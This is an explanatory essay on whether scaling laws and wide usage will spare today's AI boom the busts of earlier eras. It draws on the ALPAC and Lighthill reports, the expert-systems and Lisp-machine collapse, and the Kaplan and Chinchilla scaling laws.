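# Whether Predictable Scaling and Broad Usage Break AI's Boom-and-Bust Pattern

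## What the boom-and-bust pattern is and what would break it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do what people do by thinking, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. More than once since then, money and expectations have risen quickly, results have fallen short of the promises, and funders or customers have pulled out. The present boom is based on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and is far larger than any before it. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in AI at around $1 billion in 1985, near the height of the previous boom, and at more than $252 billion in 2024.

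Many people argue that this boom will not end as the earlier ones did, because progress now follows measurable laws and because so many people already use and pay for the product. Whether they are right depends on what "end" means. A boom is a period in which money, firms and expectations in a field grow much faster than before. A bust is a sharp fall after a boom, and it can take four forms:

- A research-funding winter is a lasting fall in money, jobs and interest for AI research.
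- A vendor collapse is the failure of most firms that sell the technology.
- An investment bust is a sharp fall in share prices, lending or capital spending tied to the technology. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips.
- A capability stall is a period in which the best systems stop getting better at a useful rate.

"AI winter" is the common name for a research-funding winter, often together with a vendor collapse. The phrase dates from 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In his scenario, the big government programs in the United States and Japan fail, every startup goes under, large companies lose interest, and money for anything connected with AI dries up. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, quotes the speech in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*,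 a column in Communications of the ACM.

The events McDermott imagined happening together can also happen separately. LISP machines were expensive workstations designed to run LISP, the programming language of most AI research. Their market collapsed in 1987, as cheaper general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems caught up, but federal funding for AI research did not fall with it, at least not right away. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) shows that this funding rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Almost all of the 1988 increase went to applied work, and funding outside the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program fell from $165 million to $159 million.

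### The usual history

Most accounts of AI's busts begin with machine translation. During the Cold War, American agencies wanted Russian scientific papers in English, and a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM made this seem achievable soon, though it used simple sentences chosen in advance. Ten years later the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC (1966) reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and expected none soon. In one study it cited, readers of raw machine output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. Human editors could correct the output, but at Georgetown the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary ones.

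The government also had little need for more translators. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a review of the report thirty years later, notes that the government had no vacant translator posts, while more than 500 translators had registered in the Washington area. He credits the report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, though he thinks people can exaggerate its effect. Georgetown's funding had already stopped after 1963, and projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. He also doubts the spending figure that later writers repeat. ALPAC's total was $19.8 million, but much of the Air Force's share seems to have gone to computer equipment, and Hutchins puts American spending on translation research itself nearer $12–13 million.

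In Britain the damage came from a mathematician outside the field, Sir James Lighthill of Cambridge. The Science Research Council, which funded AI research in British universities, asked him for a general survey of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a bridging category called "building robots". Lighthill found some respectable work in the first two categories but little to justify the third.

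Lighthill's main technical criticism was that researchers had ignored the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of combinations a program must search as solutions require more steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible versions and a ten-step plan has ten billion, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He also concluded that general methods had failed, and that programs worked only when their designers supplied extensive, detailed knowledge about one problem.

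A historical overview published with Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among the British academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. It also presents the report as commissioned to provide an unbiased view, but Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh.

In the usual history, the last bust came at the end of the 1980s, after companies had spent heavily on expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Startups failed, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, another of his *Communications of the ACM* columns, that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But he found no sign that universities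 dropped their AI courses, and he points out that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Whether the 1970s had a winter

Summaries of AI's history often list two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and one from the late 1980s. Haigh denies that the earlier one happened. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, his December 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he reports that SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on artificial intelligence, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, to 3,500 by mid-1978, well into the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the decade.

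Membership is a weak measure of how much money was in the field, since a person could join without a grant or a job there, and Haigh calls his count a first step. But his count is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest, which is part of what people mean by an AI winter.

The elite laboratories lost mainly their freedom. In the 1960s, Pentagon contracts with almost no conditions had supported MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Then in 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002) describes how George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, applied this emphasis on military use to AI. Heilmeier complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". He demanded milestones, cut basic research in AI, and cut speech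 research drastically when it missed its benchmarks. At the start of the 1970s, the agency's computing office split its money about 60 to 40 between basic and applied work. By the end of the decade the proportions had roughly reversed, and Heilmeier had held the office's total budget flat.

How much money the big three lost is less clear. The National Research Council found that AI funding to them did not "even diminish much", while SRI, a California institute that had committed itself to robotics, suffered when DARPA moved funds out of that area. Roland reports that DARPA's total funding fell steadily in constant dollars from 1970 to 1976, so a flat grant probably bought less each year. Haigh adds that people from these few places gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs, which may be why tighter funding for them was recorded as a winter for the whole field.

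If he is right, the boom-and-bust pattern rests on fewer cases than the usual history implies. AI had one broad winter, at least in the United States and Britain, and several narrower busts, in machine translation, British AI, and basic research at DARPA.

### The argument that this boom differs

The number of cases matters because people who expect another bust usually appeal to a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to guide the forecast. A bust looks likely if the class is earlier AI booms, but the forecast is less clear if the class is business software that came out of research laboratories. Haigh points out that relational databases reached the market through startups at about the same time as expert systems and became standard.

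People who think earlier AI is the wrong class point to how the new systems work. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers run huge amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better; how badly the model still predicts text it has not seen is its loss. In post-training, developers shape the model for particular tasks, often by rewarding answers that a computer can check. The argument then runs as follows:

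1. Progress is predictable. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's loss to its size, its training data and its compute (the number of calculations that go into it), let developers estimate what a larger model will gain.
2. The systems are general. One model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a patient's question.
3. Gains do not depend on one application. If AI disappoints in one market, developers can go on improving and selling it in others.
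4. Usage and revenue are large, so customers now carry part of a cost that sponsors used to carry alone.
5. Earlier booms lacked these things.
6. Therefore the pattern should not repeat.

The historian Haigh draws some of the same contrasts in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*. He describes 20th-century AI as funded by government and rarely applied outside the laboratory, and contemporary AI as funded by investors and widely applied on the platforms of big technology companies.

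Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion could still be false. The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that earlier booms ended because they lacked these features. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Lighthill's report is the best support, since he blamed methods that did not generalize and gained little from faster computers, the opposite of how premises 1 and 2 describe today's models. ALPAC fits too, because the product was poor and few customers needed it. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was so exposed to the whims of government agencies, and the one he thinks may matter most is that it had no technology with clear commercial potential. His other two reasons, the concentration of work in a few laboratories and the need for large, expensive computers, are less comforting now.

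The cuts at DARPA are a mixed case. They came from Vietnam-era politics, and better AI would not have prevented them, but usefulness did decide which projects survived. Roland explains that Robert Kahn's computer-networking projects, part of the work that led to the Internet, prospered under Heilmeier because they were already having a real effect on the military. The LISP machine makers count against the hidden premise. Their customers moved to cheaper hardware that did the same job, and firms can lose customers this way even when the technology they sell is general, popular and improving.

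The lack of predictable scaling and broad usage explains some of the lost research funding fairly well, but it explains poorly what happened to the hardware firms. The older record contains little evidence about investment busts because governments paid for so much of the early work. The present boom depends on private money, so Congress could not end it by amending a defense bill. But shareholders and lenders can withdraw their money, a risk that a government agency's AI program never faced.

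### What would count as a repeat or a break

Evidence that the boom-and-bust pattern has broken has to come from what happens after a shock or serious disappointment, or from growth that settles down without one. A boom that is still running has not yet broken the pattern. The thresholds below are rough, and a reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Kind of bust | The pattern repeats if | The pattern breaks if |
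|---|---|---|
| Research-funding winter | Research money, research jobs and conference attendance fall together and stay well below their peak for five years or more | Money and jobs hold up through a market fall or a technical disappointment, or recover within two or three years |
| Vendor collapse | Most firms that live by selling AI close or sell themselves cheaply | Most of the leading firms cover their costs from customers after outside funding tightens |
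| Investment bust | AI share prices, lending or capital spending fall by something like half and stay down for a year or more | Spending growth slows to a rate that revenue can support, without a fall of that size |
| Capability stall | New models bring little gain on useful work for about two years, although developers keep spending | The best systems keep improving at a useful rate, even if developers change their methods |

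Whether a fall in investment is a bust depends on its size and length, since share prices often dip and recover. Senator calls it "realism" when a boom deflates slowly until people understand what the technology can and cannot do, and he regards that as the best outcome.

Capability is the easiest of the four to misjudge from how well the field is doing. In 1984 an IBM speech recognition system could transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, after a decade of AI winter, programs on ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech. IBM had never classed the work as AI, Haigh notes, and after the bust some companies kept building rule-based systems under other names. A count of money, jobs or progress therefore has to include such work even when it isn't called AI, or it will overstate the decline.

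## What the expert systems boom achieved and why it ended

The argument that this boom differs depends on earlier booms having lacked measurable progress, broad use and paying customers. The expert systems boom of the 1980s is the best test of this, because private companies as well as governments put money into it. It produced working systems, attracted paying customers and led to very large savings in at least one case. Most of the firms that sold the technology still failed or had to change their business.

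### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the if-then rules. The inference engine is a general program that applies those rules to the facts of a particular case. One early system was MYCIN, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built to help doctors choose antibiotics. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, gives one of its rules, which runs roughly like this:

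- If the infection is meningitis,
- and the stained culture showed no organisms,
- and the infection may be bacterial,
- and the patient has serious burns,
- then there is some evidence that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a cause.

An engine can chain such rules in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. In backward chaining, it starts from a possible answer and looks for rules and facts that would support it. With either method, the program can list the rules it used, which mattered because users distrusted answers without reasons.

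"Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules from their answers, ran the rules on test cases, and went back to the specialists to find out which rule had caused each mistake. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. Because the engine was separate from the rules, a company could also sell it without rules, as a "shell" for customers to fill with their own.

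### The XCON case

The most famous commercial expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the VAX line of computers. A VAX customer chose from hundreds of components, and a typical machine needed about 90 of them. Many orders lacked an essential part or included incompatible ones. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC engineer Polit, reports that the company's technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production, and that several attempts to automate the job had failed.

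John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the problem in December 1978. His program, R1, became known inside DEC as XCON. McDermott (1980) describes a version with 772 rules, of which 480 dealt with configuring computers and the rest held the general knowledge needed to apply those rules. One rule, in simplified form, assigned a disk drive to two suitable controllers if they could share it, it had no controller yet, and both controllers were free. R1 applied such rules to extend a partly finished design until it was complete. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computing time.

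McDermott spent the first four months learning the basics from DEC staff and two manuals, and ended with a program that could handle only the simplest orders. Over the next four months, DEC's experts pointed out mistakes, and he corrected each faulty rule or split it in two. In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each, and found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott fixed the rules, the program configured all 50 orders correctly, but he had already used those orders to correct it, so the result did not show how often it would fail on new ones. A teaching page, Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives a more useful figure of 95 to 98 percent accuracy, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986.

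The same page puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system. These are the company's own claims, and DEC had reason to overstate the savings because it also sold computers for AI work.

Keeping the program useful took far more work than DEC had expected. The engineers who took it over in 1980 knew neither AI nor the programming language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. Polit concluded that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC trained people for this work with a 14-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. New products kept adding work. XCON had 2,500 rules within a few years and 6,200 by 1987, when DEC was changing about half of them every year. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff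 maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's team.

Even at $150,000 a person, a high figure for 1989, those 59 people would have cost less than $9 million a year. If the savings were close to what DEC claimed, XCON paid for itself several times over. But DEC was an unusual customer, because it had a constant flow of complicated orders, each with a configuration that either worked or didn't, and it had been the main hardware supplier to AI laboratories throughout the 1970s. A company with fewer decisions to automate would have gained much less from a system that was about as hard to maintain.

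### How large the industry was

Accounts of the boom include figures for what companies and investors put in, what vendors earned, and what forecasters expected vendors to earn, which are easy to confuse. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the annual review in a newsletter for expert system builders, is one detailed source on vendors' income near the end of the boom.

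| Quantity | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial investment in AI | 1985 | About $1 billion | Senator |
| Sales of expert systems | 1985 | $74 million | Phillips |
| Sales of Lisp machines | 1986 | $200 million | Phillips |
| Income of US vendors of expert system tools, including consulting | 1989 | $105 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
| Revenue of the AI industry | About 1990 | Around $400 million | Phillips |
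| Expert system sales as forecast in 1986 | 1990 | $800 million | Phillips |
| AI market as forecast in 1986 | 1990 | $2 billion to $12 billion | Phillips |

None of these numbers is exact. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year. The newsletter's editors called their method "less than scientific". They asked vendors and customers, checked other estimates, and adjusted the results until they more or less agreed. A competing report they reviewed gave figures about twice as high.

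The gap between forecasts and revenue is too wide for counting errors to explain. Revenue came to about a fifth of the lowest forecast for 1990 and a thirtieth of the highest. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) found a similar gap, in which forecasters had put the market at $4 billion and it turned out to be roughly a tenth of that. Cutter Information Corp. estimated that tool vendors' income still grew by 19 percent in 1989, after the bust had begun, but investors had paid for growth several times faster than that.

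Organizations also put expert systems to use. The newsletter counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems at work in early 1990 and several thousand smaller ones, for jobs such as help desks and equipment repair. About a third of use was in manufacturing, a quarter in defense and other government agencies, and under a fifth in finance. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* lists 440 business systems that published papers described as in use. This sample probably makes the systems look more successful than they were, since companies prefer to publish their successes and a paper written in a system's first year cannot show whether it lasted.

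### What became of the systems

To find out whether commercial expert systems lasted, Gill took a 1987 catalog of them and followed up on an important subset by telephone. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, but about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that the reasons for abandoning systems were mostly managerial. Systems that had met their technical and economic goals were abandoned because users did not accept them, the developers left, nobody had planned the handover from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. It is hard to judge whether a third still running is low without knowing how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running five years later. But the causes Gill found weaken the argument that a technology is safe from a bust because it works, since many of the abandoned systems did work.

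Gill's results also conflict with how people in the market saw it. In early 1990 the editors at Cutter Information Corp. wrote that "the AI winter is over". They said that the weak vendors were gone or failing, that corporate buyers had grown steadily more confident for three years, and that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. They considered Aion and AI Corp the best-placed firms. Those two agreed to merge in 1992, and a larger software company absorbed the combined firm in 1995. The editors may have been right that companies were building new systems, even while the older ones in Gill's sample fell out of use. But they were writing a newsletter for expert system developers, so they also had an obvious interest in good news.

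### Rules and their limits

Writing rules was expensive because each new subject needed its own. A bank could not reuse DEC's rules about disk controllers, and what people learned on one project did little to make the next one cheaper. Haigh blames the failure of the software market mainly on a shortage of skills. Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists, then found that maintaining the systems required hiring specialists who were also scarce and whose wages the boom had driven up.

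Expert systems were also brittle. They could perform well inside the area their rules covered but give unreliable answers at its edge. Senator also notes that they lacked common sense, could not learn from experience, and handled incomplete information badly. MYCIN recommended antibiotics about as accurately as physicians did, but Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that solved it saved doctors little time. The same was largely true in other professions, and good results on a hard, well-defined task were a poor guide to economic value.

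Douglas Lenat's Cyc project was the most ambitious attempt to fix brittleness. Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, and he estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. The project began in 1984 and was expected to take ten years. In 1989 its leaders thought they needed five more years, and in 1999 Phillips reported an estimate of around another ten years before a consumer product. Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules but did not become the general foundation Lenat had imagined.

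Cyc is the clearest support for the claim that progress in earlier booms was unpredictable. Its builders could count its rules and estimate how many more they could write in a year, but they could not reliably predict what the program would be able to do with them.

### Lisp machines

Hardware makers failed for a different reason. In the 1970s, Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers and needed more memory than those computers could easily supply. Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt of MIT's AI laboratory therefore helped design a computer for Lisp, with a prototype in 1974. Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and Symbolics, which Knight joined, both grew out of the laboratory in 1980.

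The machines were very good, with windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools at a time when most computers had none of these. LMI built its first ones by hand, priced them at $100,000 each, and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Symbolics raised money faster, and by 1986 it had 58 percent of the market, against 13 percent for LMI and 12 percent for Texas Instruments, which could afford to sell at a loss.

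Specialized hardware is worth its price only while general-purpose hardware is much worse. Large manufacturers spread the cost of each new chip over far more customers than Symbolics had, so their machines improved quickly and stayed cheap. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Phillips judges the Symbolics machine much better than a rival workstation from Sun Microsystems but twice as expensive, and the Sun was good enough for most buyers. She writes that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one.

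LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, after raising about $40 million. Texas Instruments gave up its Lisp computers in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in January 1993. Symbolics had worsened its position in 1986, the year before its market collapsed, by signing ten-year leases on offices for staff it expected to hire. It spent years trying to sublet the space.

### Business models

Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group led the market for expert system software, and by 1986 they had raised $72 million between them. They mainly sold shells, expecting each customer's own computer department to add the knowledge, but most departments couldn't. The shells were hard to use, and many were written in Lisp, so somebody had to connect them to corporate databases and programs in other languages. Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive.

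The vendors ended up doing the work themselves, as consultants. This kept customers happy but made it hard to grow profitably, because a consulting firm has to hire more people to grow, while a software company can sell another copy at almost no cost. Venture capitalists had funded the vendors as software companies. Carnegie Group got 90 percent of its revenue from custom work in 1986 and still got 70 percent that way in 1990. As of 1989 it had never made a profit. Phillips, who interviewed more than 20 people from the industry, also blames founders who came straight from universities and talked to customers about forward and backward chaining instead of the customers' problems.

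The "vendor collapse" that followed was uneven. Phillips lists what had become of 13 companies by 1999 and marks only three as bankrupt: LMI, Symbolics and the software firm Palladian. Most of the others survived by changing their business or joining a larger company, often in customer service software. But her list covers the better-known firms, and many small sellers of PC tools disappeared in the late 1980s. By 2026, Senator notes, none of the four leading software vendors was left.

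### Government money and the 1984 panel

Governments had helped start the boom. In 1981 Japan launched the Fifth Generation project, in which government, universities and industry aimed to make AI practical by 1992. Feigenbaum warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless Washington funded a national effort in expert systems. He was not neutral, since he had cofounded three companies in the field. Britain responded to Japan with its Alvey program, and DARPA with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The fear of Japan proved groundless, since the Fifth Generation project missed many of its goals.

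DARPA had promoted Strategic Computing to Congress by promising military applications. The plan assumed that expert systems, computer vision and language understanding would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. This assumption resembled today's faith in computing power but had much weaker support. A faster computer applies a set of rules more quickly, but it doesn't extend what the rules cover. When most of the projects disappointed and the Reagan administration cut budgets, DARPA moved its computing money toward high-performance machines for numerical work.

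The cuts hurt vendors because the government was both a sponsor of research and a large customer. Firms with close ties to the leading university laboratories had won early government contracts and later struggled without them. When Carnegie Group lost its defense business in 1992, it lost 40 percent of its revenue. But DARPA's cuts cannot have started the vendor collapse, because LMI was bankrupt by April 1987 and several software firms closed in 1987 and 1988, while total federal spending on AI research was still rising.

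Some researchers had warned of trouble. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI winter", though he did not expect his worst case, or even a milder version of it, to happen. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. (John McDermott, who built XCON, was a different member of the panel.)

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried because large companies were opening AI groups faster than universities could train people to staff them. He feared that when the groups fell short, company presidents would complain to senior defense officials, and research would lose its funding even if the technology only needed more time. Schank counted himself among those who had promised too much. Ten years earlier, he had expected to solve certain problems within a decade, and he hadn't. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought that interest in AI across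 government was healthy, that level-headed people were in charge, and that funding was likely to continue once it had started.

Schank predicted more accurately what would happen at companies. The abandoned systems Gill describes, whose developers had left and whose priorities had changed, look much like what Schank described. The evidence that corporate complaints then turned the government against AI is weaker, since Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to budget cuts and the agency's own failed projects.

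Conference attendance began its long decline after 1986, two years after the panel. Researchers dropped expert systems sooner than users did. Senator found that expert systems had disappeared from paper titles at the main American AI conference by the early 1990s but still appeared every year at a companion conference that accepted only papers on systems in use.

### Why relational databases did not bust

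A relational database stores information in linked tables that a user can search and combine. Haigh sees similarities between the early histories of relational databases and expert systems that go beyond timing. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Universities and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and researchers in both fields won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. The startups that sold each technology had close ties to universities. Yet Oracle, the best-known database vendor, became one of the world's most successful companies.

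Haigh attributes the difference to companies' struggle to build the skills that expert systems required. Databases need trained staff too, so skills probably don't explain all of it. Companies already had customer lists and invoices to put into a database, but to fill an expert system shell they had to get unwritten knowledge from busy employees. Database training also carried over from one application to another. Someone who learned to run a payroll database could run a sales database, but the rules for configuring a VAX computer were useless for approving a loan.

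The database industry succeeded in the 1980s despite heavy promotion, academic founders and early doubts about whether the technology was practical. Ordinary departments could use databases for many jobs without rebuilding them for each one, which they could not do with expert systems. Large language models look more like databases in this respect. However, one successful technology cannot prove what makes a boom last, particularly when the historian chose it because it succeeded.

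### Which causes have counterparts today

The cost of writing rules has the weakest parallel in today's AI. Senator treats large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, one that learns from internet text instead of interviews with specialists. This removes the bottleneck that limited XCON's imitators. It also moves much of the expense from the customer to the developer, who must pay for training before selling anything.

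Language models have a weakness that partly resembles the brittleness of expert systems. They can respond sensibly to requests that no one prepared them for, which no expert system could do. But Senator points out that nobody has curated their knowledge, some of which may be wrong, and that people can hardly examine it because it takes the form of billions of numbers. DEC's engineers could at least find the rule that had caused a mistake and rewrite it.

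AI again uses specialized hardware, now made by stronger companies. Lisp machines came from small companies, such as Symbolics, that sold mainly to research laboratories. Today's AI chips work alongside other computing equipment and come from some of the richest corporations, above all Nvidia. These corporations can survive a price war that would have put Symbolics out of business, but they are still vulnerable to what starts such a war, a cheaper product that does the job nearly as well.

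Managerial failure could recur with any technology. Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing in 2025. Gill's study found that companies gave up expert systems that had met their goals, so this failure rate may not reflect the models' abilities. It still matters, because companies could abandon generative AI even where it works.

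The biggest change is in scale. Vendors in the 1980s never found a mass market, and losing a few contracts could cripple a company. By 2025, 78 percent of organizations were using AI for at least one purpose, according to figures Senator quotes. Research has also become more concentrated on a single approach. At the main American AI conference, Senator counted eight papers with "expert" in the title in 1980, one with "large language models" in 2022, and 264 in 2025. He deliberately leaves out whether the models can reason or will keep improving, so his comparison is more about markets and research fashions than about capability.

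Expert systems never quite disappeared. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, where it became one feature among many. Senator hopes that large models will likewise become components of larger systems. That would be good for users and perhaps for research, but the original vendors of expert systems gained very little from this outcome, since Oracle's customers paid Oracle for the vendors' ideas.

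## What scaling laws predict and what they leave open

Cyc's builders could not predict what adding more rules would achieve, but developers of large language models can forecast one result of scaling before they pay for a large training run. They can train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how well the large model will predict text. The claim that AI progress has become predictable starts from this ability.

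"Predictable scaling" can mean that a developer can forecast a model's loss, its performance on a particular task, its average score across many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), or its economic value to its users. Investors need to forecast economic value, but the evidence for predictability is strongest for loss.

### The formula

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would always give that token a probability of 1, so its loss would be zero.

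*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C.
- L∞ is a floor, the loss that remains however large C becomes. Text always contains some surprises, since nobody can be sure which word will follow "Her name was".
- A is a constant that sets the size of the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor.
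- α is the exponent, which sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

Similar formulas relate loss to model size or the amount of data. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), research on such curves goes back to 1993, but they became central to the field with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curves to language models ranging from 768 parameters (adjustable weights) to 1.5 billion, and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute.

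With that exponent, multiplying compute by 10 divides the reducible loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, a cut of about 11 percent. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, which is a little over a million.

Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with no floor, so in their version the whole loss is reducible. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to about 8.6 × 10^19 calculations. Their constants give these values:

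| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 26% |

The last row is far beyond any model the researchers trained, and the exact losses depend on the text and how a program splits it into tokens. They saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end of their data but wrote that it would have to flatten eventually.

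The million-fold figure also depends on leaving out the floor. If a loss of 3.0 included a floor of 1.5, an 11 percent fall in the total would remove about 22 percent of the reducible part. At that rate, the reducible part would halve with roughly 700 times the compute. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains that later researchers added a floor because it fitted their data better. With or without a floor, returns diminish steeply, because each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying an already larger compute budget by the same factor.

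### How later work corrected the first law

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Many developers took a similar approach. GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher, released in 2020 and 2021, had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and their developers trained each of them on about 300 billion tokens.

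Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and wrote the loss as a function of both size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, with different values from those in the simpler formula. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from limited training. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so for a fixed number of calculations, a larger model must train on fewer tokens.

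The team looked for the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varied model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula above to all the results. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that size and data should grow about equally. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much data.

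The earlier error came mainly from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step shifts the weights. Developers lower it gradually during training, and results are best when the reduction ends as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so their measurements from partway through a run made short training look worse than it was. They also relied on smaller models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the curve bends slightly at larger sizes.

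Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, would do better if trained with the same compute on about four times the data. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher and the even larger Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

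Chinchilla gives investors reason both to trust scaling laws and to be cautious about them. Its specific forecast came true, but for about two years beforehand, developers had used an equally smooth curve to build models several times too large for their budgets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may do better to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then cost less to produce.

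The Chinchilla formula also describes existing models better than it predicts larger ones. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it matched Hoffmann's data well when they fitted it to all of the data at fixed compute budgets. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more, its predictions were noticeably worse. Their own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes at each training step, gave useful forecasts at up to 1,000 times the compute. But the largest models in their experiments had about 2 billion parameters and used less than one petaflop/s-day each, so the result is little evidence about the biggest commercial training runs.

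Researchers do not agree on why scaling laws hold. One popular idea is that the curves reflect similar regularities in language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. Without an accepted explanation, developers can check that a curve has held so far, but they can't tell in advance where it will stop applying.

### From loss to a named task

Customers buy models for their performance on particular tasks, not for a lower loss. A bank wants a model that reads loan applications correctly, and a hospital wants one that summarizes patient notes without leaving out an allergy. To forecast performance on a task, researchers look for a second curve that relates a model's loss to its accuracy on that task.

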